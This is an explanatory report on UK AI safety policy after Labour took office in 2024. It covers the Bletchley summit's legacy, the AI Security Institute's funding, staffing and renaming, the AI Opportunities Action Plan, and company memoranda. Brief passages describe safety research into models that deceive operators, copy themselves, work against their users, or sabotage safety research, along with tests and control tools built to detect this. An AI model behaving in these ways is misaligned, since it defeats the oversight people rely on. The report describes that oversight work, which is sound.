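# The Labour government and the Bletchley AI safety agenda after July 2024

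## What Labour inherited in July 2024 and how to tell what survived

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the dangers of the most capable AI systems, at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre. In the weeks around the summit, the government also created a state institute to test AI models, obtained promises of access from the companies that make them, started a series of further summits and commissioned a shared scientific report. It chose not to legislate. Together, these choices make up the Bletchley agenda. Sunak lost the general election of 4 July 2024, eight months after the summit. Labour has governed since, under Keir Starmer until July 2026 and then under Andy Burnham.

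The Bletchley agenda concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies make these models. A model that drafts letters and writes software may also help somebody plan a cyber-attack. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse among the possible misuses. He described the loss of human control over AI as an unlikely but extreme risk. He complained that only the developers tested their own models, while competition gave them reasons to hurry.

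### The two days at Bletchley

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and were most worried about cyber security and biotechnology. They promised to build a common scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies in response, including methods for testing models. They also promised to support an international network of safety research and to meet again in 2024.

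The declaration sets no timetable beyond the next meeting and creates no body to check whether countries comply. It expressly allows countries to differ according to their circumstances and laws, and a government could honour all of it without passing an Act.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list. The participants agreed that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders assessed them. Governments would share the results with other countries where a model was to be sold, when they could do so safely.

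How much the companies had promised is less clear. A UK government press release described a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone, while Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding. By February 2024 ministers were telling Parliament that the developers had committed to sharing their most powerful models with governments. The chair's statement contains no such commitment. In it, the companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, so any further promise must have been made elsewhere.

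A second weakness is that the statement makes each government responsible for ensuring that models "developed within their countries" are evaluated, while most of the companies on the list are American. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company. Britain could still cite a clause that preserves every government's duty to protect its own citizens from models on sale in its country, but that clause gives British officials no right to see a model before its release.

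### Five things left to the next government

The testing institute was the most solid part of what Labour inherited. Sunak announced it in his October speech and launched it on the summit's second day. It was formed from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months hiring researchers. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, would stay in post and the researchers would get priority access to new public supercomputers. The institute started with the £100 million the government had already put into the taskforce, a sum Sunak claimed was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. He also promised to keep investing for the rest of the decade, but the launch announcement gave no annual figure.

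The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) tasked the institute with minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate models, carry out safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its first evaluations would cover whether a model helps people do harm, for instance with weapons or cyber-attacks; how it affects society, through bias or manipulation; how well its safeguards withstand attack; and whether it shows abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that could put it beyond human control.

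According to the same paper, the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any model as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. If its staff found a dangerous capability, they could warn the developer and the government, but somebody else would have to act. Ministers spoke of a "permanent footing", and Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent structure. But no Act of Parliament created the institute, so a later minister could rename, move or shrink it without legislation. In February 2025 Kyle (2025), Labour's first technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute.

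An institute of this kind depends on the second item, access to models. Sunak said in October 2023 that companies had already given Britain "privileged access", which no other country had. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024) mentioned a pledge of "priority access" and reported that testing had begun. Neither phrase specifies how early, how fully or for how long the institute would have access to a model. The paper also warned about relying on goodwill, because intense competition might pull companies away from the public interest and voluntary arrangements would become much harder to run if more firms learned to build such models.

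The third item Labour inherited was the series of summits. South Korea had agreed to co-host the second with Britain, and France to host the third. The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, and Sunak called the general election on its closing day. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

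This was much more definite than anything at Bletchley, since an outsider could at least check whether a company had published its framework on time. The harder part of the promise was left to the companies. Each sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, with no penalty for being wrong. The deadline also fell after the election, so how much the promises were worth would become clear only under Labour.

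The fourth part was the shared scientific report. Sunak modelled his proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed, and according to the UK government's *State of the Science Report* (2023), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. Bengio chairs a group of academic writers, the participating countries nominate an advisory panel, and the British institute houses the secretariat. The writers summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which presumably made it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and later editions came out under Labour.

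The last thing Labour inherited was a position on law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," Sunak said in October 2023. He cited a general presumption in favour of innovation and a lack of knowledge, asking how anybody could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The second reason matters more here because it should gradually disappear if an institute set up to improve the government's understanding of frontier AI succeeds.

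The UK government's February 2024 paper partly followed that logic. It says every country will eventually need to legislate, and suggests that a British law might cover the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Officials would identify these developers by the computing power used to train a model and by its results on capability tests. Possible duties included transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance rules.

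The paper then sets out the conditions that would have to be met before ministers acted. They would need to conclude that existing safeguards were no longer enough, and to have found targeted measures that would reduce the risk. They would also have to lack confidence that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, and to judge that existing legal powers were inadequate. Finally, they would need to be confident that a legal duty would reduce the risk significantly without unduly limiting innovation and competition. The conditions are demanding, and ministers alone decide when they have been met. The paper promised an update on the subject by the end of 2024, but the election came first.

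### Who held office

Responsibility for AI changed hands several times, and under Burnham it also changed departments.

| Prime minister | Cabinet ministers responsible | Minister for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, Conservative, to 5 July 2024 | Michelle Donelan (science, innovation and technology) | Viscount Camrose, 2023 to 2024 |
| Keir Starmer, Labour, 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026 | Peter Kyle, then from September 2025 Liz Kendall (science, innovation and technology) | Feryal Clark, 2024 to 2025; Kanishka Narayan, from 7 September 2025 |
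| Andy Burnham, Labour, from 20 July 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds (business, innovation, science and trade); Louise Haigh (Cabinet Office) | Kanishka Narayan, attending Cabinet |

Burnham dissolved the technology department and merged most of it into the business department, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Kyle and Kendall among the departures. Narayan is therefore the only minister who held the AI brief under both Starmer and Burnham. He now works in two departments, and the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists the AI Security Institute under his Cabinet Office role.

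### A test of survival

A minister can praise the Bletchley summit in a speech and let everything that came out of it wither. Another might never mention it and double the institute's budget. Four questions help to separate the two cases:

1. Is the item still stated government policy?
2. Does it have money or legal force behind it?
3. Does it produce results, such as tests, reports, agreements or published company frameworks?
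4. Does it hold when a company or a foreign government refuses?

The baseline is 5 July 2024, the day Starmer took office. None of the five items had a statutory basis then, so the lack of one later does not count as a decline. An item counts as kept if its purpose is the same and none of the four answers has worsened. It counts as strengthened if at least one answer has improved, for example through a larger budget or a legal power to demand a model, and none has worsened. It counts as altered if it continues with a different purpose, or if one answer has improved and another has worsened. It counts as dropped if ministers have abandoned it or only the words remain.

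The fourth question is the hardest test, because voluntary arrangements look much like binding ones until someone disagrees. It also has the least evidence, because companies and governments do not usually announce that they have refused a request, and an institute that depends on their goodwill has a reason not to disclose the refusal.

On 5 July 2024, the summit series was stated policy. The governments at Bletchley had said in writing that they would hold further summits, and France had agreed to host the next. The series had little funding or legal basis, since no treaty established it and each summit depended on a government offering to host. It had produced the declaration, the testing statement, the Seoul commitments and the interim scientific report. It had no way to compel a country that refused to attend or sign. The testing session at Bletchley had gone ahead without China, which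 suggests that the organisers could continue with fewer participants, though the resulting agreement would cover less of the world.

Labour had not changed the summit series by that morning, so its grade on that day is "kept". A permanent secretariat with its own budget would have raised the grade to "strengthened". Summits that continued but shifted mainly to investment would count as "altered", even if a British minister attended every one.

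Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Sunak's government had considered rules for the same companies, but had set no date and had attached the conditions described above. Labour's promise therefore went further than anything it inherited. If no bill appears, Labour will have broken its promise to voters, but it will also have continued Sunak's approach. A critic who mentions only the broken promise will miss how much of the Bletchley agenda survives through inaction.

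Not legislating is continuous with Sunak's policy only while his government's reasons for waiting still hold. In the February 2024 paper, his ministers said that they did not yet understand the risks and that voluntary promises might be enough. If the institute's tests provide that understanding, and the behaviour of companies or their models then shows the promises to be inadequate, a government that still does not legislate would need reasons of its own.

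## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the turn to growth

In August 2024, its second month in office, Starmer's government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, £800 million of this was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a network of public machines for AI research. The Edinburgh computer was to be "exascale", or capable of at least a billion billion calculations a second, and the university expected it to run 50 times faster than any computer then in Britain. The cut mattered to the Bletchley agenda because Sunak had offered researchers at the testing institute priority access to new public supercomputers.

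City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that a further £300 million for the AI Research Resource survived because the previous government had already distributed it. Ministers said that the Conservatives had announced the cancelled funding without putting it in a budget. Kyle told a parliamentary committee that November that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). Andrew Griffith, his Conservative opposite number, had said in August that officials expected the department to underspend that year. Both men could have been right, since a department can underspend in one year and still have no allocation for a machine that takes several years to build. The university had spent £31 million on a building to house the supercomputer. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can't continue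 its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, asked for a long-term plan that would outlast changes of government.

Ten months later the government restored most of the money, and in one case promised more than it had cut. In June 2025 the Treasury confirmed up to £750 million for Edinburgh and Starmer promised an extra £1 billion for AI computing, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. The *UK Compute Roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2025, gives 2027 as the Edinburgh machine's expected start date. Officials had not settled the machine's size in June, so it is unclear whether it will match the one Edinburgh lost. The roadmap also guarantees the AI Security Institute dedicated computing time, a firmer offer than the priority access of 2023.

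### Clifford's fifty recommendations

Shortly before the cuts became public, Kyle had asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, to write a plan for the British AI industry. DSIT published the resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January 2025, with 50 recommendations in three parts. Thirty concern what Clifford called foundations: computing, data, skills and regulation. Nineteen aim to get public services and businesses to use AI. The last is to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in British companies and win the country a stake in frontier AI.

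The best-known target is to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. According to the later roadmap, that means going from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. Clifford argued that this would need much less than twenty times the money, because each pound spent on AI chips in 2030 should buy eight times as much computing. He also warned that the country would have to "run to stand still". Even that may be optimistic, because the plan assumes in a footnote that computing requirements grow fourfold every year, or about a thousandfold in five years. A twentyfold expansion would help British academics a good deal, but on that assumption it would not keep them level with the frontier companies.

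Starmer endorsed the plan on the day it came out. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), ministers agreed to 47 of the 50 recommendations and partly agreed to two, which concerned a licensed archive of British media and visas for graduates of leading AI universities. They responded to the remaining one, on letting AI developers mine copyrighted text and data, by referring to a consultation. The table lists every recommendation that deals with safety, regulators or the institute.

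| No. | What Clifford recommended | What ministers answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reduce the security and sustainability risks of AI data centres | Agreed; details to follow in a computing strategy |
| 20 | Create a headhunting team for elite AI researchers, some of whom might join the institute | Agreed to consider how |
| 23 | Keep supporting and enlarging the institute, and say quickly how Britain will regulate frontier models | Agreed; promised to consult on legislation and to make the institute a statutory body |
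| 25 | Fund regulators to build up their AI capabilities | Agreed; departments to assess the need before the 2025 Spending Review |
| 26 | Include safe AI innovation in the guidance that departments give regulators | Agreed, where the law allows such guidance |
| 27 | Work with regulators to speed up AI in priority sectors, for instance through sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products | Agreed; a new Regulatory Innovation Office to choose the sectors |
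| 28 | Require all regulators to report each year on how they have enabled AI innovation | Agreed, but as a request, and only to regulators with significant AI activities |
| 29 | Pay for tools that check whether AI systems work as claimed, and expand the institute's grants for safety research | Agreed to seek extra money |

Two of the 50 recommendations, numbers 23 and 29, are mainly meant to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. The count rises to six under a broader definition that includes any recommendation that mentions safe AI, the security of AI infrastructure or the institute, or that funds regulators to understand the technology. This adds numbers 5, 20, 25 and 26. Numbers 27 and 28 count under neither definition, because their aim is for regulators to promote AI. In number 28, Clifford went further and suggested that if regulators remained too cautious, ministers should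 consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the power to license trials that override sector rules.

A low count was partly to be expected, because Kyle had commissioned advice on industry and adoption, and the government already had an institute working on the dangers. The content of recommendation 23 also matters more than its share of the list. In it, Clifford called it essential to clarify how frontier models would be regulated, and ministers replied with their promise of a law. The growth plan thus contained one of Labour's most specific written commitments on safety, which was due in spring 2025.

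### Safety as a purpose or as a condition

Ministers could have treated safety as the purpose of AI policy and accepted slower adoption where the two conflicted, or treated it as one of the things adoption needs, like electricity or trained staff. Both views are compatible with the same institute and the same tests, so the difference shows mainly when safety requires giving something up.

The argument for making safety the purpose is that AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to spread their products, and investors to pay for it, but much weaker reasons to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. On this view, a government with limited money should spend it on what the market will not fund. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, takes this argument much further. It would turn the institute into a regulator with power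 to license the training of any model that uses more than 10^25 calculations, and to prohibit systems that surpass humans at general tasks. One difficulty is that a British training licence would not cover a model trained in the United States, although the group also proposes licences for data centres and for developers who build on such models.

Clifford made the opposite case in the plan DSIT published. If AI keeps improving quickly, he wrote, countries with companies at the frontier will shape science, technology and work, and without such companies Britain could find those decisions "made entirely outside our borders". If progress slows, the country will still benefit from using existing systems. He called this an asymmetric bet because he thought investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. He also thought a stake in the industry would give Britain influence over how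 it handles safety. He proposed judging every policy by whether it helped people trying to do "new and ambitious things" in Britain.

The bet is a good argument for buying computers, but it does not settle how to rank growth and safety. It weighs investing too little against investing too much, and the worst result of investing too much is, roughly, wasted money. When a government is deciding whether to delay a dangerous model, going ahead could lead to an attack or an accident. The claim about influence is stronger. Britain has few ways to compel an American company, but a company with offices, customers and research partners in Britain may be more willing to listen to its government, although Britain may also have more to lose by antagonising that company.

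Labour chose the second view and said so openly. On 29 January 2025 Kyle sent the Commons science committee the final International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment commissioned at Bletchley. In the covering letter, Kyle (2025) began with the new plan for growth and wrote that steps on safety and public trust had put the government "in a position to harness AI's incredible potential". A year later his successors called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth".

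This makes sense, since patients and benefit claimants will not use systems they distrust. But public trust responds to some risks much better than to others. If a government chatbot gives people wrong advice about their pensions, complaints will arrive within days and usage will fall. If a popular model could help a trained biologist make a pathogen more dangerous, its ordinary users would notice nothing, and adoption figures would look strong until someone used it that way. Those rarer dangers were the reason for the Bletchley summit. A policy that values safety for the sake of adoption needs a separate reason to keep addressing them, and under Labour the institute mostly supplied that reason.

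Reactions to the plan were less divided between growth and safety than one might expect. The law firm Taylor Wessing gave its verdict in the title of *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). Another firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025), regretted that ministers had not clarified the rules companies would face. Its concern was commercial, but it wanted a decision about legislation, as safety campaigners did. ControlAI cited the promise of a statutory institute to argue for a regulator.

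The industry's main trade body, techUK, wanted more public computing. In *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it objected that the country was losing its chance to lead because of the delays, and that nobody had worked out what non-AI research needed. It also complained that the plan did not mention the exascale programme that ministers had paused. Clifford had excluded conventional scientific computing from his review, though he noted the general need for an exascale machine and urged ministers to resolve the matter quickly.

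### Agreements with the companies and with Washington

A month after the plan, ministers began signing agreements with the companies that the promised frontier AI bill would cover. Kyle signed the first with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 13 February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is chiefly about using Anthropic's models to help people find government information and services. On safety, the company and the institute "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI. It contains no investment figure, only an intention to explore support for start-ups, universities and the security of the AI supply chain. The government later chose Anthropic to build and pilot an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, starting with help for jobseekers.

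The OpenAI agreement of July 2025 is broader and vaguer. According to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will look for uses of AI across government and business, possibly in justice, defence and education. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government offers data-centre builders easier planning and better access to power, but the memorandum specifies no sum or site. Cooperation on safety "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Neither this memorandum nor Anthropic's commits the company to giving the institute a model before its release.

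Google DeepMind's agreement, dated 11 December 2025, is accompanied by more safety research. MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025) reported that it runs for 36 months, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) lists preparing Britain for transformative AI among its aims. A separate research agreement between the company and the AI Security Institute, described in the Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, provides for shared data, joint publications and staff collaboration. One research subject is how to monitor the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, which may show whether the model is pursuing something other than its task. Another is the effect of AI on the labour market. Claridge's *UK Government partners with Google on AI deal*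 (2025) reported that the company would open an automated research laboratory in Britain in 2026 and give British scientists priority access to its tools. The UK government said that the memorandum included no financial commitments.

All three memoranda are voluntary and leave the government free to buy from competitors. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the OpenAI text non-committal for that reason, but suggested that officials who come to depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favour it in policy. The right to switch supplier only partly addresses this worry, because dependence comes from daily use and the cost of moving. The government is already Anthropic's customer and research partner, and would also become its regulator if the promised law ever passed. The memoranda contain no sign that ministers traded regulation for cooperation, but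 by signing them ministers gave themselves more to lose from a dispute with the companies.

The agreement with the United States followed the same pattern. On 18 September 2025, between the OpenAI and DeepMind agreements, the two countries signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The memorandum of understanding, published by the White House, commits both sides to "pro-innovation" AI policy and to promoting exports of chips, data centres and models. The safety provision comes last in its list of AI projects. Under it, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are to develop best practice in measuring models, improve understanding of the most advanced ones and exchange staff.

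The deal is not legally binding and does not commit either government to spend money. Either can end it by giving notice. In December 2025, the UK government credited the deal with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in November alone. Companies might have made some of those investments anyway, so the figure may overstate the deal's effect.

### What the government had delivered by January 2026

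In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the UK government reported that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. This is the government's own assessment, and the commitments were often modest. On several procurement recommendations, for example, DSIT had promised only to "scope" options. A recommendation can therefore count as met before anything has changed for a hospital or a business.

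The most visible results were in infrastructure. The government had designated five AI Growth Zones and attributed £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs to them, though the same report lists taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as unfinished work. It had switched on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and planned to increase Cambridge's supercomputing capacity sixfold by spring 2026. The Sovereign AI Unit had up to £500 million to invest, with its next phase due in April.

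On safety, ministers reported that the institute, which by then employed more than 100 researchers, had tested 30 frontier models. They had also set up an £11 million fund for assurance, which means checking AI systems for people who buy or use them, and were funding a new measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory. Ministers had called for evidence on an AI Growth Lab, a milder version of Clifford's proposal for a body that could override sector rules. The lab would supervise trials of products that current regulation hinders.

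Public computing was to receive up to £2 billion by 2030 and the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, compared with £240 million for the institute in the 2025 Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget. These sums are only a rough guide to priorities, because they cover different periods and computers cost more than researchers. The government plainly did not deprive the institute of money to pay for growth, but it had fallen behind on the part of recommendation 23 that would have constrained companies. The anniversary report's passage on safety and regulation does not mention the promised consultation on legislation, which was by then more than six months late.

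### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's career connects the two governments more closely than any minister's. He was Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, and Kyle later commissioned him to write the Action Plan. *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published* (Whittaker, 2025) noted that while writing it he was chair of Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor he had co-founded. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious scientific research. Starmer then made him his adviser on AI opportunities. By September 2026 he had left that post and accepted one at Anthropic, and he intended to keep chairing ARIA.

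This can be read as evidence of continuity, since Clifford, who helped to convene the summit, also told Labour to keep enlarging the institute that came out of it. It equally shows how few people advise British governments on AI, and how easily they move between the state, investors and the companies that the state is supposed to test. In the plan, Clifford urged Britain to be "the best state partner" to those building frontier AI. He wrote that more than a year before the Anthropic appointment became a public issue, and the timing alone is no reason to think that he had the job in mind.

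Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, objected to Clifford holding both posts. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September 2026 (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she described the Anthropic job as a global lobbying role and saw "a clear conflict of interest" in his continuing to chair a body that spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. She asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence and what assessment it had made before agreeing that he could stay. She also asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from leaving ARIA, intentionally or not.

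Finally, Onwurah asked whether any conflict of interest would be too serious to manage through recusal, which means leaving the room when a decision touches one's other interests. Recusal works well enough when such decisions are rare, but at ARIA they might be common, and a chair who steps out of a vote may still know what the agency is funding and why. She asked Narayan to reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish his response.

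## Funding, renaming and placing the AI Security Institute

In January 2025 ministers accepted Clifford's advice to keep enlarging the AI Security Institute, but their first spending plans only kept it going. DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26. The June 2025 Spending Review provided another £240 million for the following four years, and in its research plans to 2029/30 DSIT (2025) divided this into £60 million a year, enough to "maintain current operations". The first real increase came in the autumn Budget of 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute another £120 million.

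| Funding | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting sum under Sunak, from 2023 | £100 million | About £57 million, if it lasted until March 2025 |
| Labour's budget for 2025/26 | £66 million | £66 million |
| 2025 Spending Review, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | £60 million |
| The same four years with the 2026 Budget's addition | £360 million | £90 million |

The £57 million figure is a rough estimate. Sunak's government gave no yearly breakdown, so the figure assumes the £100 million was spread evenly over the 21 months from July 2023, roughly when the taskforce started hiring, to the start of the 2025/26 budget. If ministers added to the sum in that time, Sunak's yearly figure was higher. The £90 million is also uncertain, because the Treasury announced the extra £120 million without saying when the institute would get it. If it is spread over the three financial years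 from April 2027, it would bring the budget to £100 million a year. On either assumption, the institute will have at least 50% more per year than it had under Sunak, before adjusting for inflation.

Labour's record would look much weaker without the Budget. The Spending Review cut the institute's yearly budget by 9%, to £60 million, and froze it for four years. With inflation at 2%, that sum would be worth about £55 million in 2029/30, measured in 2025/26 prices. DSIT's research plans cover nine organisations and programmes, and the institute is the only British body among them with less money in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, though payments to European Union programmes also fall. Over the same period, the budget of ARIA, the research agency that Clifford chairs, more than doubles from £184 million to £400 million. In June 2026, two months after the lower budget began, the institute's website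 still listed its budget as £66 million a year.

The £240 million also came out of the money for growth. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that it was part of the £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so about an eighth of the plan's funding went to the institute.

Burnham's office gives a larger figure for the 2026 Budget. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes "another £500 million" for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's £120 million is presumably the part for testing, which would make its share about a quarter. techUK's *Budget Bytes* counted at least £415 million for AI security, made up of the institute's money, £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million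 for a national "Cyber Shield". That leaves up to £85 million of Downing Street's total unexplained. Downing Street also said the £500 million came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, which does not match the institute's £240 million either.

techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its own submission to the Treasury. It may seem odd for an industry's trade body to lobby for a bigger inspector, but this one cannot fine a company or stop a release. techUK values it as a source of expertise and of British influence abroad.

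Even the frozen budget was large by international standards. In May 2026 Satariano and Mozur, in *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Arabic version of a New York Times report, put the American counterpart's funding at about $10 million for the year. At the exchange rate they used, the British institute's £60 million was worth about $80 million.

### Staff and research grants

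The AI Security Institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, two months before the election, and more than 100 by January 2026. Staff numbers roughly tripled under Labour while the yearly budget barely changed. The most likely explanation is that the institute had been unable to hire fast enough to spend its first £100 million on people, although some of that money may have gone on computing.

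Hiring was hard because the institute competes for staff with the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Satariano and Mozur describe Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He runs the red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The institute may attract staff partly through its access to computing power, which hardly appears in its budget. It advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment.

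The institute also funds outside research. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on systemic AI safety, which covers how society copes with AI as well as the models themselves. It announced 20 recipients in April 2025. A separate Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to the UK government, also offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on problems such as protecting critical systems from failure.

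The Alignment Project, the largest of the institute's grant programmes, funds research on how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That total includes other organisations' money, so it does not show how much the British government spent. The programme's size matters for the argument over the institute's new name because it supports research on models that might act against their developers' wishes.

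### What Kyle changed in February 2025

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, and ten days later wrote to Onwurah to explain why. He said the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Sunak had already mentioned all of these in his speech before Bletchley.

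Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". He told Onwurah that his department was dealing with both through other work, such as a programme on assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, the interior ministry. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anybody can download and run an open model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after release. He also described close cooperation with military scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security.

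After discussing crime and hostile states, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report at the end of his letter to Onwurah and wrote that risks might come not only from people misusing AI models but "from the models themselves". He said nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but the country must not ignore them while it was putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure. So despite the new name, the institute's remit still included the loss of human control, which Sunak had called an unlikely but extreme risk.

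Kyle (2025) gave the change a different emphasis in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day. He opened with the Action Plan and the prosperity it would bring, and argued that none of this was possible unless the government could mitigate the risks.

### Did the institute drop safety?

Critics saw the renaming as a move away from safety. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting crime and security threats. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told UKAuthority that it was disappointed (*AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to run the institute in autumn 2025. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency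 official as director*, saw his appointment as a further step away from safety.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its foundation, had already given the opposite view when the government announced the new name, saying that the institute had focused on security "from the start". Its early work on weapons and cyber-attacks supports his claim. But the UK government's founding paper of 2023 had a broader agenda, and what became of each part can be checked.

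| Subject in the 2023 agenda | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Whether models help people to make weapons or attack computers | Continues, with a new team on crime |
| Effects on society, including bias and manipulation | Kyle excluded bias; research on manipulation continues |
| How well safeguards withstand attack | Continues |
| Abilities that could put a model beyond human control | Has grown into separate work on alignment, control and autonomy |

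In August 2024 the institute was still planning much of its work on loss of control, and proposed to sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. After the renaming it did many more experiments. It built RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself without help, and ControlArena, a software library for studying how to supervise a model that may be working against its users. In November 2025 it published checks for misalignment in three Anthropic models, and the following April it described how it tests whether models would sabotage safety research. Both publications and the first Alignment Project grants came out under Beaumont, so this kind of work continued despite his background in intelligence.

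More staff and more capable models would have produced some of that growth whatever the institute was called. The institute also chooses what to publish, and its blog would not show any secret work for the intelligence agencies. Even so, this record is hard to reconcile with the claim that Labour stopped caring whether AI systems might escape control.

The charge is more accurate on bias, though the practical loss was probably small. The institute's May 2024 summary of its tests covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, models' ability to act on their own, and safeguards. No post on its blog before the renaming was mainly about bias. Kyle thus dropped work that the Conservatives had promised but the institute had hardly begun, at least in public.

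Excluding bias from the institute's work still leaves a gap. The institute has access to some models before the public does, while the programmes that Kyle said would handle bias do not, as he described them, test frontier models. If a widely used model treated people of different races differently when advising them on loans or medical symptoms, the government's best-equipped testers would have no particular reason to look for the problem.

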